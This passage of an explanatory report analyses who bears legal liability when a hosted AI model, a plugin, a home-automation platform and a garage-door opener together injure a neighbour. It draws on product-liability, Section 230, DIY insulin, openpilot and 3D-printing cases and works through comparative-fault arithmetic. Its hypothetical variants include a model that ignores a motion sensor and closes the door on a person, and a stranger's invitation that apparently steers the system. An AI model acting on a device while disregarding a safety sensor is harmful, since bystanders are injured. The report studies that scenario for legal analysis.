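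The Supreme Court of Texas reached the opposite result in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that Amazon had stored and delivered for a third-party seller. The court accepted that Amazon controlled the transaction and delivery, but held that this did not make it a strictly liable "seller" under the state's product liability statute, because it had never owned the remote.

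Federal safety law uses different definitions. In 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission brought a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 items that other companies had sold through its storage and delivery service. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hair dryers without protection against electrocution. The commission decided in July 2024 that Amazon was a distributor and therefore responsible for a recall, and it issued a final order in January 2025. Amazon sued two months later to overturn the order, arguing that it had only provided storage and transport and that the commission's structure was unconstitutional.

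A recall order does not compensate anyone for an injury, so even a complete victory for the commission would not give the neighbour a claim. But it would confirm that a company can have safety duties for products it never owned.

These cases are of limited help to the neighbour because Amazon took part in sales, while the homeowner installed a free plugin and Home Assistant's Marketplace received no payment. A registry that charged for plugins and took a share of the price would be much more like Amazon, at least in California. The decisions would apply more directly still if someone had bought a faulty opener through Amazon. The European Union's rule for marketplaces does not help the neighbour either, because the plugin's author is not a trader.

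### Section 230 and plugins

A US registry may also rely on Section 230, under which an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of material that others provide. A plugin is code and text written by an outsider, so a claim that a registry should have removed it closely resembles a claim against a publisher.

Amazon has had limited success with the Section 230 defence because courts could base its liability on selling a physical product rather than publishing a listing. The court in *Bolger* rejected the defence for that reason. In *Oberdorf*, the original panel ruled that Section 230 barred claims that Amazon should have added a warning to a listing, but not claims based on its role in the sale.

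*Diep v. Apple* (2024) is closer to a dispute over a plugin. People lost cryptocurrency after downloading a fake wallet app that Apple had approved for its App Store. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. It held that Section 230 barred the claims about Apple's failure to screen out the app, because they treated Apple as a publisher. The court did not apply Section 230 to claims about Apple's own statements on the store's safety, but those claims failed for other reasons.

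Section 230 could therefore protect ClawHub from a claim that it left a dangerous plugin online, but is much less likely to protect it from a claim that it falsely said the plugin was safe. The safety verdict is ClawHub's own statement, even when ClawHub uses outside scanners.

Section 230 may not protect a platform's automated recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect TikTok's automated recommendation of a dangerous video to a child, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Other appeals courts have protected automated recommendations. According to the Anthropic directory guide, Claude can suggest any listed connector during a conversation, and the directory ranks connectors by use. If Claude suggested the faulty garage-door connector to the homeowner, the neighbour would have a better argument that Section 230 does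 not apply than if the homeowner had found the connector by searching.

The platform has a weaker defence for its own software. Home Assistant publishes plugins, but its software also passes the model's command to them. The neighbour could argue that this software should have checked where the door was moving and stopped it. This design claim resembles the one that Section 230 did not block in the federal case over Snapchat's speed filter.

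### When a review creates a duty

Even without Section 230, the neighbour would need a reason why the registry owed a duty to check the plugin. One possible reason is that the registry chose to check plugins, because somebody who takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an outsider can claim in any of three situations:

- The careless work increased the risk.
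- The person doing it had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the outsider.
- The outsider or the person receiving the service relied on it, and the harm resulted from that reliance.

A certifier can also be liable for a careless statement. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, but rejected her strict liability claim. The distinction seems fair, since the publisher had made a claim about the shoes but had not designed or sold them.

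A registry's liability therefore depends heavily on exactly what it says it checked. Suppose it says it tested a plugin and confirmed that the plugin moves a door in the requested direction, but nobody ran the test. If the homeowner relies on that statement and the door injures a neighbour, the registry would have a poor defence. If the registry had said only that an antivirus scan found no malware, and the scan was done properly, the neighbour could hardly blame it for a reversed scale.

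Home Assistant avoids most of this risk for community plugins by saying that it does not test them. Anthropic similarly limits its exposure by saying that its Verified label is not a security audit. Its directory terms also say that it may test connectors but has no obligation to monitor them. The terms require developers to cover any claims their software causes, though a volunteer or hobbyist may be unable to pay.

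If the homeowner ignored a warning like the *RealWorldClaw* audit and connected the skill to a heavy door, the registry could show that it had described the danger, and most of the blame would probably fall on the homeowner. But the neighbour could use the same audit to prove that the registry knew of a specific danger and continued to distribute the skill. The registry's position would be weaker if it kept receiving reports of injuries and did nothing more.

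### Does liability punish those who check?

The practical argument against making reviewers liable is that it could discourage them from reviewing. Suppose 1,000 plugins are dangerous and a registry's scan catches 610 of them, the same proportion as the best scanner caught in the test by Xiong and Zhang. If a court held the registry responsible for the other 390 only because it had scanned them, the registry could avoid that responsibility by scanning nothing, which would leave its users exposed to all 1,000.

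Under early internet law, screening content could make a service liable for what it left up. In 1991 a federal court found CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but had not reviewed. Four years later, a New York court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened content. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which aimed in part to let online services remove harmful material without becoming liable for everything else.

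The best reply is that a registry's duty need not depend on whether it chooses to check its plugins. Under negligence, a court can ask what a reasonable registry of that size and type would do. A large commercial registry that never scanned its plugins could then be more exposed to liability than one that scanned them well and missed a few unsafe ones. The California decisions on Amazon also don't reward companies for failing to inspect products, because they base strict liability on a company's part in the sale. The court in *Bolger* added that Amazon could press its sellers to make safer products and spread the cost of injuries among its customers.

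Those reasons are persuasive for a company that earns money from each sale, but they apply poorly to a free registry run by a nonprofit, which has no sales to spread the cost over and might close in response. It would be fairer to hold such a registry responsible for carelessly failing to do what it promised, or for ignoring a danger it knew about, than for every fault it missed.

Registries also check plugins for reasons other than legal pressure. ClawHub added scanners after researchers publicised the malware there, although no court had settled whether it had to. But publicity about stolen passwords may not lead a registry to test whether plugins can move doors, especially when almost nobody records injuries from moving doors.

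In variant (b), the most useful review would be a simple trial of the plugin on a real opener after each update. Home Assistant has no duty under its present notice to run that trial for community plugins, but it might take on a duty if it started. It could reduce the legal risk by publishing which plugin version, opener and movements it had tested, and by removing the test result as soon as the plugin changed.

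## What happened when hobbyists built medical devices, driving systems and 3D printers from shared designs?

The homeowner in the garage example combined parts and instructions that strangers had supplied. Patients, drivers and owners of 3D printers had done this years before anyone connected a hosted model to a door. Some of their machines injured people, and regulators had to decide whom to pursue.

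### Insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, but too much can kill them. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin and a monitor that measures their glucose level through a sensor under the skin. Early in 2015, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and other volunteers published OpenAPS, a design for a small computer that connects the two. Every few minutes it reads the glucose level, predicts how it will change and adjusts the pump. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb developed the next such system, Loop, according to Stanford Health Care. Loop runs on an iPhone, and AndroidAPS later brought the OpenAPS method to Android phones.

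The volunteers published code and instructions but did not sell a finished device. A Loop user had to obtain the pump and monitor, build the app from the code and enter their own dosing settings. Many early users looked for old Medtronic pumps because a security flaw let other devices send commands to them. Medtronic recalled those pumps in 2019 because an attacker could have used the same flaw to change somebody's dose.

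In May 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed that a patient using a home-assembled insulin-dosing system had received an overdose. The patient's glucose sensor was authorised, but the device that converted its signal into a glucose value was not, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). The values were repeatedly too high, so the system gave too much insulin. Medical Device Network adds that it was unclear whether the dosing software had also malfunctioned. The software may have worked as intended on wrong readings. The equivalent in the garage would be a motion sensor that reported an empty room while the neighbour stood in it.

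The patient survived. The FDA had generally approved the separate components of such systems but had never tested or cleared them for use together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). Nobody has tested the parts in the garage together either.

The FDA advised patients to use only devices it had reviewed, but it accused only manufacturers of breaking the law, by marketing unauthorised monitors and components. It acknowledged that some patients built their own systems out of preference or to save money, and said it was concerned they might not fully understand the risks. It did not name OpenAPS, Loop or AndroidAPS.

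One overdose is little evidence of how safe these systems are, and later studies were mostly favourable. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using Loop. The share of time their glucose stayed in the target range rose from 67 to 73 per cent. However, the participants had chosen Loop themselves and the study had no comparison group, so their motivation may explain part of the improvement.

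Smaller studies suggest the same. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British comparison of 68 people, in which users of home-built systems spent 78.5 per cent of the time in their target glucose range, against 68.2 per cent for users of a commercial Medtronic system. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomised trial of AndroidAPS that found no safety concerns, though it had only 20 participants and each treatment period lasted four weeks.

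The best evidence comes from the CREATE trial in New Zealand. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes how researchers at four sites randomly assigned people to either an open-source system that doses insulin automatically or a pump and glucose monitor without automated dosing, and compared the groups over 24 weeks. The researchers published the results for 97 children and adults in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the open-source group and fell from 58 to 55 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for the groups' different starting points, the gap was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Two people in the open-source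 group withdrew because of connection problems.

CREATE is strong evidence that volunteers can write good dosing software, but weaker evidence about home assembly, because everyone in the open-source group had the same make of pump, the same sensor and the same app. The patient in the 2019 overdose, by contrast, had used a part that nobody had tested with the rest of the system.

The FDA solved this by setting standards for each part and finding an organisation to answer for the software. Tidepool, a diabetes nonprofit, describes three categories: pumps that can safely take commands from more than one dosing program, monitors accurate enough to dose from, and dosing software designed to work with compatible devices. Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would seek approval for a version of Loop and had applied by the end of 2020. The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023. Tidepool thereby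 took on a manufacturer's duties, such as investigating complaints and reporting injuries. According to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023), the app is for people aged six and over and requires a prescription. It asks the user to confirm a correction dose but adjusts the background flow of insulin without asking.

After clearance, Tidepool still needed a company to supply a compatible pump before patients could use the app. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their planned pump in 2023, while another maker, Insulet, was devoting its resources to its own system. A pump that uses Tidepool's software, the twiist, went on sale in the United States in 2025. In the meantime, people willing to assemble the volunteers' version did not have to wait for a pump maker. Volunteers still maintain Loop and AndroidAPS, and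 no well-known court ruling holds any of them liable for an injury.

### Driver assistance

George Hotz, a hacker famous for unlocking the first iPhone, founded comma.ai in 2015. The next year, the company announced the comma one, a $999 device that would help an ordinary car steer and control its speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent comma.ai a letter before the company had delivered any devices.

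NHTSA wrote to George Hotz's company that it feared the comma one "would put the safety of your customers and other road users at risk" (The Truth About Cars, *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, 2016). The agency urged the company to delay sales until it could ensure that the product was safe, and attached an order to answer 15 questions, with fines for missing the deadline. It also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect (Fortune, 2016). Hotz cancelled the product the next day, complaining that the agency had opened with threats, so NHTSA never had to decide whether the comma one was defective.

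About a month later, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and early hardware designs, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Anyone with the skill could now build the system, but there was no finished product for NHTSA to keep off the market.

The company later went back to selling hardware and left the buyer to install the software. Its current device, the comma four, also costs $999. It attaches to the windscreen, connects to the car's electronics and takes about 15 minutes to fit. According to the project's page for *openpilot*, the owner chooses the software during set-up by entering a web address, either for comma.ai's official version or for a "fork", a version that somebody else has modified.

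This arrangement lets comma.ai argue that it sells a small computer with cameras and that the owner decides what the computer does. The argument has become less convincing because the company now stores the most commonly installed software on the device before shipping it, so a buyer who follows the standard instructions does little design work. The company also advertises the combination as "hands free driving for the car you already have".

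On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot, covering about 30,000 devices, after five crashes in which three people died and eleven were injured. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the agency confirmed the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes. The agency's early review suggests that openpilot may have failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane.

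One of the crashes closely resembles an accident with a faulty plugin. In February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit a stationary police car that had its warning lights on, and two of the Toyota's back-seat passengers died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) reports that the Toyota had FrogPilot, a fork by outside developers. comma.ai requires fork developers to keep its driver monitoring and its limits on abnormal commands, but this does not guarantee that every device complies. According to 汽车商业评论, responsibility would point to the fork's developers if the fault was in a feature they added, and to comma.ai if it was in the original vision model or safety code.

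In a Missouri crash in September 2025, a Honda hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 miles per hour. Honda says, based on a police report and lawsuit documents, that the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. comma.ai's devices have a camera that monitors drivers for inattention, so investigators need to know whether it was working, what warnings it gave and what happened when nobody responded. In some cars openpilot controls only the steering and the car's own cruise control manages the speed, so investigators also have to establish which system was in control and which software was running.

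The crashes also show why safety limits are hard to choose. According to IT之家, comma.ai designed openpilot to restrict how hard it can brake or accelerate. This prevents a software error from slamming on the brakes in fast traffic, but it also restricts braking when there really is a parked car ahead. Limits are easier to choose for a garage door, because stopping the door is nearly always safe.

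NHTSA is still at the preliminary stage, when it gathers evidence. It could close the case, investigate further or seek a recall. comma.ai is still selling the comma four and released a new version of openpilot in October.

### 3D printers and fires

In 2005, the engineer Adrian Bowyer started RepRap at the University of Bath to design a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. The project published its designs for anyone to use and change. Hobbyists built the printers at home, and companies soon sold kits based on the designs.

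Hobbyist 3D printers melt plastic in a nozzle at around 200 degrees Celsius. A sensor measures the nozzle's temperature, and a controller switches the heater on and off to keep it steady. If the sensor comes loose, its reading drops, so the controller keeps heating a nozzle that is already hot, and in the worst case the printer catches fire.

Volunteers added an overheating check to Marlin, free firmware (software built into a device) that many printers run. By default, the controller shuts the heater off if the measured temperature stays more than four degrees below its target for 40 seconds. A second check does the same if the temperature fails to rise when the heater first comes on.

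But the improvement reached only printers that had it installed. The Anet A8, a popular cheap kit of the late 2010s, came without the protection, and some owners reported fires. Other owners published instructions for replacing the firmware. Reviewers began testing printers for the protection, and the larger makers gradually included it. Most reports of fires came from owners' posts, so it is hard to say how common the fires were or how many the new firmware prevented.

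Safety regulators have an easier task when a company sells the whole printer. Bambu Lab, a large maker of finished printers, recalled its A1 model in 2024 because the cable to its heated bed was prone to damage. Nobody could have recalled RepRap printers in the same way, because builders bought heaters, motors and power supplies from many different shops, and the project did not know who the builders were. There is no well-known judgment against a RepRap designer over a fire, although an insurer may have privately settled a claim against a kit seller.

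People often publish hardware designs under the Open Hardware Licence from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Like free-software licences, it disclaims warranties and liability, but its disclaimers also cover products made from the design. Version 2 places the entire risk of a product's use, quality and performance on the person who accepts the licence. As far as the law allows, it also excludes claims against the designer for negligence and product liability, but a third party harmed by the product, such as a neighbour whose house burned down, would not have accepted those terms.

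The licence mainly protects people's freedom to use and share the design. Under its strictest variant, anyone who supplies a product must make their version of the design available. No variant requires anyone to test the product or keep a safety feature. A kit seller could remove the overheating check from a design and still comply if they met the licence's terms on notices and sharing.

### Bambu Lab's restrictions

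In January 2025, Bambu Lab announced firmware that would stop unauthorised software from controlling its printers. Outside programs would still be able to read a printer's status, but not start a print over the network, move the printer's parts or set its temperature. Bambu Lab's *Firmware Update Introducing New Authorization Control System* (2025) confirmed that Home Assistant users would no longer have full control of their printers after updating.

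Bambu Lab gave two reasons for the restriction: its servers were under pressure from up to 30 million unauthorised requests a day, and an attacker who reached a printer could create a physical danger by controlling its moving parts and heaters. The company applied the restriction even to printers that did not use its online service, arguing that malicious software on another device in the house could still reach them.

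Owners protested, and within days Bambu Lab promised a "Developer Mode" that would preserve outside access (Frey, 2025, *Bambu Lab Responds to Security Update Controversy, Promises ‘Developer Mode’*). Owners who chose it would get no support from the company for that mode and would be responsible for securing their own networks. By June, both the restriction and the new mode had reached the company's cheaper printers (Frey, 2025, *Bambu Lab’s Controversial ‘Authorization Control’ Hits Budget 3D Printers*).

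The dispute resumed in 2026, this time over Bambu Lab's online service. Developer Paweł Jarczak published a modified version of OrcaSlicer, a free program that prepares designs for printing. In *Setting the record straight on Cloud Access and Community*, Bambu Lab complained that his version identified itself to the company's servers as official software. The company accepted that anyone could modify and share its open-source code, but said that "a license for code is not a pass to our cloud infrastructure".

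The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, accused Bambu Lab of breaking the licence on which the company's own program depends, in *SFC's Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026). The company then stopped its legal pressure on Jarczak, according to Notebookcheck's *Bambu Lab backtracks after SFC accuses company of AGPL violations*. The Conservancy also launched a funded project to replace the company's private networking software. Bambu Lab's retreat did not settle the legal questions, but the company's distinction between publishing code and running a service is useful for thinking about hosted models.

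### Gun files

Courts and legislators have focused far more on printed guns than on printer fires. In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that Cody Wilson co-founded, published files for a mostly plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days, before the US State Department demanded their removal under its arms export rules. Defense Distributed complied, but copies were already circulating elsewhere.

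Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was censoring speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, because the harm to national security might be permanent if the government later won. In 2018 the government agreed to settle and allow publication. Several states then sued, and a federal judge blocked the change. The government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's export rules in 2020, and an appeals court decided in 2021 that judges could not review that transfer. Under those rules, anyone posting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet generally needs a licence.

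This litigation left open whether such a file is protected speech or more like a machine part. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, contrasts the litigation with *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court upheld federal rules on kits of unfinished gun parts. The Court accepted that "weapon" can describe an unfinished object with a clear purpose, but it did not have to consider instructions or code.

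New York and California have now turned to regulating the printers themselves. New York's law, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, will require printers to compare each design with a library of known gun parts and block any that are too similar. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement will not start until 2029, or later if an expert panel finds the technology is not ready. Barros Farrar adds that the law makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without the necessary firearms licences.

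California's governor signed AB 2047 and several other gun measures on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). Legislators had weakened AB 2047 considerably during the summer. The June version would have banned any printer that was not on a state list of models whose makers had attested that they block the printing of guns (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

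The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes both the state's rules and its sales ban depend on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. From July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to two years to write its own rules. The ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that. If ASTM published a standard before July 2027 and the department used all its time, the ban would start in mid-2030. The department can stop checking if there is still no standard by July 2029.

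Everytown, a gun-control campaign group, says the delay gives experts time to advise and manufacturers time to adapt. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that ASTM will never publish such a standard, because many gun parts have the same shape as harmless objects, and that the law is therefore "effectively neutered". He is probably too confident, because software could recognise exact copies of well-known files, and a standard might require only that. But he is right that it is much harder to recognise altered files without also blocking ordinary parts.

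Even if blocking worked perfectly, California's law wouldn't cover a hobbyist who builds a printer from a RepRap design for personal use, because it will regulate the sale of printers. The final law also omits a provision from an earlier version that would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in certain circumstances.

### Whom the authorities pursued

| Machine | Who assembled it | Whom the authorities approached |
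|---|---|---|
| Insulin systems | Patients | Companies marketing unauthorised parts, and later Tidepool |
| Driving systems | Car owners | comma.ai |
| 3D printers | Hobbyists and kit buyers | Mainly companies selling finished printers |
| Printed guns | Printer owners | Publishers of gun files, and now sellers of printers |

Publishing a design has usually been legally safer than selling a device. The FDA tolerated volunteers' code for years but required Tidepool to obtain clearance before marketing a version of it. The European Union makes a similar distinction by exempting non-commercial free software. Gun files are the clearest exception, because their publishers intended people to make weapons and governments treated publication itself as dangerous. Someone who publishes a plugin for opening garage doors is much more like Loop's developers. Someone who published a plugin for aiming a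 rifle would have less reason to expect the same tolerance.

Authorities also tend to deal with whoever they can find. Outside developers work on FrogPilot, but comma.ai has an address, a factory and products that NHTSA can order it to recall. This approach is practical and often puts responsibility on the organisation best able to fix the problem, but it can discourage organisations from coming forward. Tidepool took years to obtain clearance for software that patients were already using, and then had to meet obligations that the volunteers did not have.

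The people who assembled the machines carried much of the remaining risk, which seems fairest for those who built insulin systems. These patients knew a great deal about their illness, watched their own glucose levels and were usually the ones who would suffer if the system failed. They also had a medical reason to accept the risk, since automated dosing improved their glucose control. The passengers in Louisiana had not necessarily agreed to rely on modified software, and the other people on the road certainly had not. The neighbour under the garage door is in much the same position as those road users. Evidence that informed users can manage a home-built system safely is therefore only a limited argument for excusing its suppliers when a bystander is hurt.

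### Is a hosted model like a published design?

Once people have copied a design, its publisher can't recall or change their copies. The State Department could make Defense Distributed delete its files, but not retrieve the 100,000 copies people had already made. Marlin's developers had no way to install a new overheating check on someone else's Anet A8.

Unlike a volunteer whose old code is still in circulation, a provider that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, because its own computers produce every tool call. If the provider knows the model ignores motion sensors and doesn't fix it, it supplies a faulty model with each new request, which makes its position considerably worse than the volunteer's.

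Bambu Lab's distinction between code and servers supports this view, because a model provider also controls who may use its service. A provider that uses this control to ban a customer would be inconsistent if it then compared itself to the publisher of a blueprint when someone is injured.

A model provider can correct its model overnight, but it cannot refit an obstruction sensor. It also knows far less about its customers' machines than comma.ai does, because comma.ai designs its device for particular cars and its software uploads driving data by default. If comma.ai still struggles to establish which software was running before a crash, a model provider would have more trouble working out what happened in a garage.

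Controlling a product remotely can also create a hazard that a published design avoids. A Loop user can keep a version that works, and Bambu Lab let owners stay on older firmware if they accepted the loss of security fixes. Customers of a hosted model can't keep an old version after the provider retires it. Suppose the homeowner tests the assistant 50 times with someone standing in the garage, and it leaves the door open every time. If the provider then replaces the model with one that is better at most tasks but less careful with sensor readings, the test results no longer apply, even though nothing in the house has changed.

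The platform, the plugin and downloaded models such as Llama are more like published designs, because they run on the homeowner's computer and their authors cannot force anyone to install a fix. In variant (b), where the plugin reverses the door, the volunteer is in much the same position as someone who contributed faulty code to Marlin.

Comma.ai's case is the closest of these to the garage, because a company sells one part, outsiders modify another, the owner combines them and strangers may be in the way. NHTSA has named comma.ai's hardware and openpilot in its investigation, even though at least one of the cars seems to have been running someone else's version of openpilot. If the agency concludes that comma.ai should have prevented unsafe forks from running on its devices, injured people will be able to use that finding against other companies that keep control over part of a home-built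 system. If it instead holds the fork's developers responsible for their changes, suppliers of the original parts will cite that decision in their defense.

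## How is the loss divided, and who can pay?

After the Louisiana crash, investigators have to separate the effects of comma.ai's device, the outside developers' changes and the driver's attention. A court hearing the neighbour's claim would also have to decide how much each party owes, and who bears the loss if one of them has no money. State laws in the US differ on who bears that loss.

### Percentages of blame

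Most US states use comparative fault, in which the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, assigns each party a percentage of the blame. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* uses one set of percentages for both negligence and defective products, so a jury could assign part of the blame to the homeowner for negligence and part to the model provider for a defective model. No formula determines the percentages, so two juries could divide the blame for the same accident quite differently.

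A Texas jury can also assign part of the blame to the injured person. If it put 10 per cent on the neighbour for leaning under a raised door, the court would reduce the award by 10 per cent. A neighbour who was more than 50 per cent to blame would get nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose the wrist heals badly and the neighbour's loss comes to $200,000. The jury finds the neighbour blameless and puts 40 per cent of the fault on the user, 20 per cent on the plugin author, 20 per cent on the device maker, 15 per cent on the model provider and 5 per cent on the platform. These shares are invented to illustrate the rules. The plugin author has no money or insurance.

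Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The neighbour collects $160,000 and has to bear the plugin author's $40,000.

Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can demand the full $200,000 from any party that can pay, including the platform. That party can then claim contribution, which is repayment of the others' shares, but it will get nothing from the plugin author.

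Reallocation is a compromise in which the court divides the missing $40,000 among the four remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The user has 40 of their combined 80 percentage points of fault, so the user covers half of the missing sum and owes $100,000 instead of $80,000.

| Party | Fault | Pays under several-only liability | Pays under reallocation | Most the neighbour can demand under joint and several liability |
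|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40% | $80,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Plugin author | 20% | $0 of $40,000 | $0 | Nothing collectible |
| Device maker | 20% | $40,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Model provider | 15% | $30,000 | $37,500 | $200,000 |
| Platform | 5% | $10,000 | $12,500 | $200,000 |
| **Neighbour receives** | | **$160,000** | **$200,000** | **$200,000 in total** |

Contribution shares aren't always based on fault. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that under this model law, which many states adopted at least in part, "pro rata" shares are equal. If five parties split $200,000 equally, each owes $40,000, four times what the platform would owe if shares were based on fault.

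The main argument for joint and several liability is that an innocent neighbour should not lose money because one of several wrongdoers is broke. The objection is that it encourages the neighbour to pursue whoever is richest, which here is probably the model provider, however small its part in the accident.

### What different states do

Texas combines the rules. A party normally owes only its own share, but one that is more than 50 per cent at fault can be made to pay everyone's share. Nobody passes that threshold in the worked example, so a Texas neighbour would collect $160,000. A homeowner found 50 per cent at fault would owe $100,000, but at 51 per cent could owe the full $200,000.

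Minnesota has the same threshold. The Minnesota Legislature's *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007) also required courts to reallocate uncollectible shares, but a later case removed much of that rule's effect. Alice Staab was hurt when her husband pushed her wheelchair through a school doorway and over an unmarked five-inch drop. According to Justia's *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*, a jury awarded her $224,200 and divided the fault equally between the diocese and her husband, whom she had not sued. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that reallocation could not make a party that was only severally liable pay more than its own share, so the diocese owed half.

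The neighbour could face a similar problem if they would rather not sue the homeowner. Under several-only liability, they would give up the homeowner's $80,000 share, because the other parties don't have to cover it.

The 2007 statutes had a separate rule for products, which divided an uncollected share only among the other companies that made or distributed the product. If a court treated the plugin as a product and the platform as its distributor, the neighbour could argue that the platform should cover the plugin author's $40,000. The platform would reply that the reasoning in *Staab* should also protect it.

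Colorado generally limits each party to its own share, while Connecticut makes an exception for shares that nobody can collect, according to a survey by the law firm White and Williams. Arkansas limits how much a court can add to a party's share. A party that is 10 per cent at fault or less pays only its own share, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a summary by a group that campaigns for limits on liability. The platform would therefore still owe $10,000. The injured person has only ten days after the judgment to ask for the increase, under the *2019 Arkansas Code* published by Justia.

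In California, parties are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and wages, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If $120,000 of the neighbour's loss were economic and $80,000 were for pain, the neighbour could collect the full $120,000 and 80 per cent of the $80,000, or $184,000 in total. In strict liability cases, companies in one product's chain of distribution may be jointly liable for the whole loss, though White and Williams note that California courts have disagreed about this.

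When several wrongdoers cause the same damage, English law generally makes each of them liable for all of it, and a court then divides the loss among them as it considers fair.

### How the four variants move the shares

The worked example spreads the blame across all five parties, but each variant of the accident would concentrate it differently. The percentages below are again invented. The last column assumes that the plugin author and the stranger pay nothing and everyone else pays in full.

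| Variant | User | Plugin author | Device maker | Model provider | Platform | Stranger | Collected under several-only liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model ignores the sensor | 35% | 0% | 10% | 35% | 20% | – | $200,000 |
| (b) Plugin reverses the door | 0% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% | – | $40,000 |
| (c) User disabled the sensor | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | $200,000 |
| (d) Stranger's invitation | 10% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 50% | $100,000 |

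The choice of rule makes little difference in variant (a), where every party at fault can pay, but a large one in variant (b). There, several-only liability leaves the neighbour $160,000 short, while full reallocation would make the device maker and the platform pay $100,000 each, although each bears only 10 per cent of the fault. Either company might also persuade the jury that it did nothing wrong, and would then owe nothing under any of the rules.

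In variant (d), the defendants would want the jury to blame the stranger as much as possible. Texas lets them name an unknown criminal as "John Doe" and have the jury assign that person a percentage of the responsibility, which can reduce their own shares. They must raise the allegation within 60 days of their first formal answer to the suit and plead facts that make a crime reasonably probable. The court must later remove John Doe from the case if another party objects and the defendants have no real evidence that the stranger was responsible.

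In Texas, a defendant cannot seek contribution from a party that has settled, so a provider worried about joint liability could settle with the neighbour early and leave the case. The court then subtracts the settlement from the award. Texas also gives a valid promise of reimbursement priority over its contribution rules, so an agreement between the homeowner and the provider could override the jury's division of the loss between them.

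### If the homeowner is the one injured

If the door hits the homeowner instead, with the same loss and shares as in the worked example, the homeowner's own 40 per cent comes off first, which leaves $120,000. Under joint and several liability, the homeowner could collect all of that from one solvent supplier. Under several-only liability, the homeowner also loses the plugin author's $40,000 share and collects $80,000.

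Under a reallocation rule like Minnesota's, an injured person who was partly at fault bears part of the missing amount. The homeowner would absorb $20,000 of it and collect $100,000. All these figures assume that the provider's terms do not reduce the homeowner's claim. Those terms would not reduce the neighbour's claim.

Variant (c) would be much worse for the homeowner. A homeowner who was 90 per cent to blame would recover nothing in Texas, and at most $20,000 in a state that reduces awards in proportion to fault but has no cut-off.

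### Proving what happened

The jury can only choose sensible percentages if it knows what caused the door to close. In an interview for *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), Yoav Levy pointed out that a hacked robot, a robot with faulty software and a badly configured robot can all do the same damage, but each cause may make a different party, and a different insurer, responsible. Levy runs Upstream, which sells monitoring for connected machines, so he has an interest in stressing the problem. The garage accident supports his point, though, because all four variants look the same from the driveway.

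Three sets of records could help to tell them apart.

| Record | What it may contain | What it can't prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's copy of the exchange | The message sent to the model, its reply and the version used | Which way the door moved |
| Platform's log in the house | Each action, with its target, time and cause | What the opener did with the command |
| Records from the opener or its maker's online service | Commands received and, on some equipment, each movement of the door | Why the command was sent |

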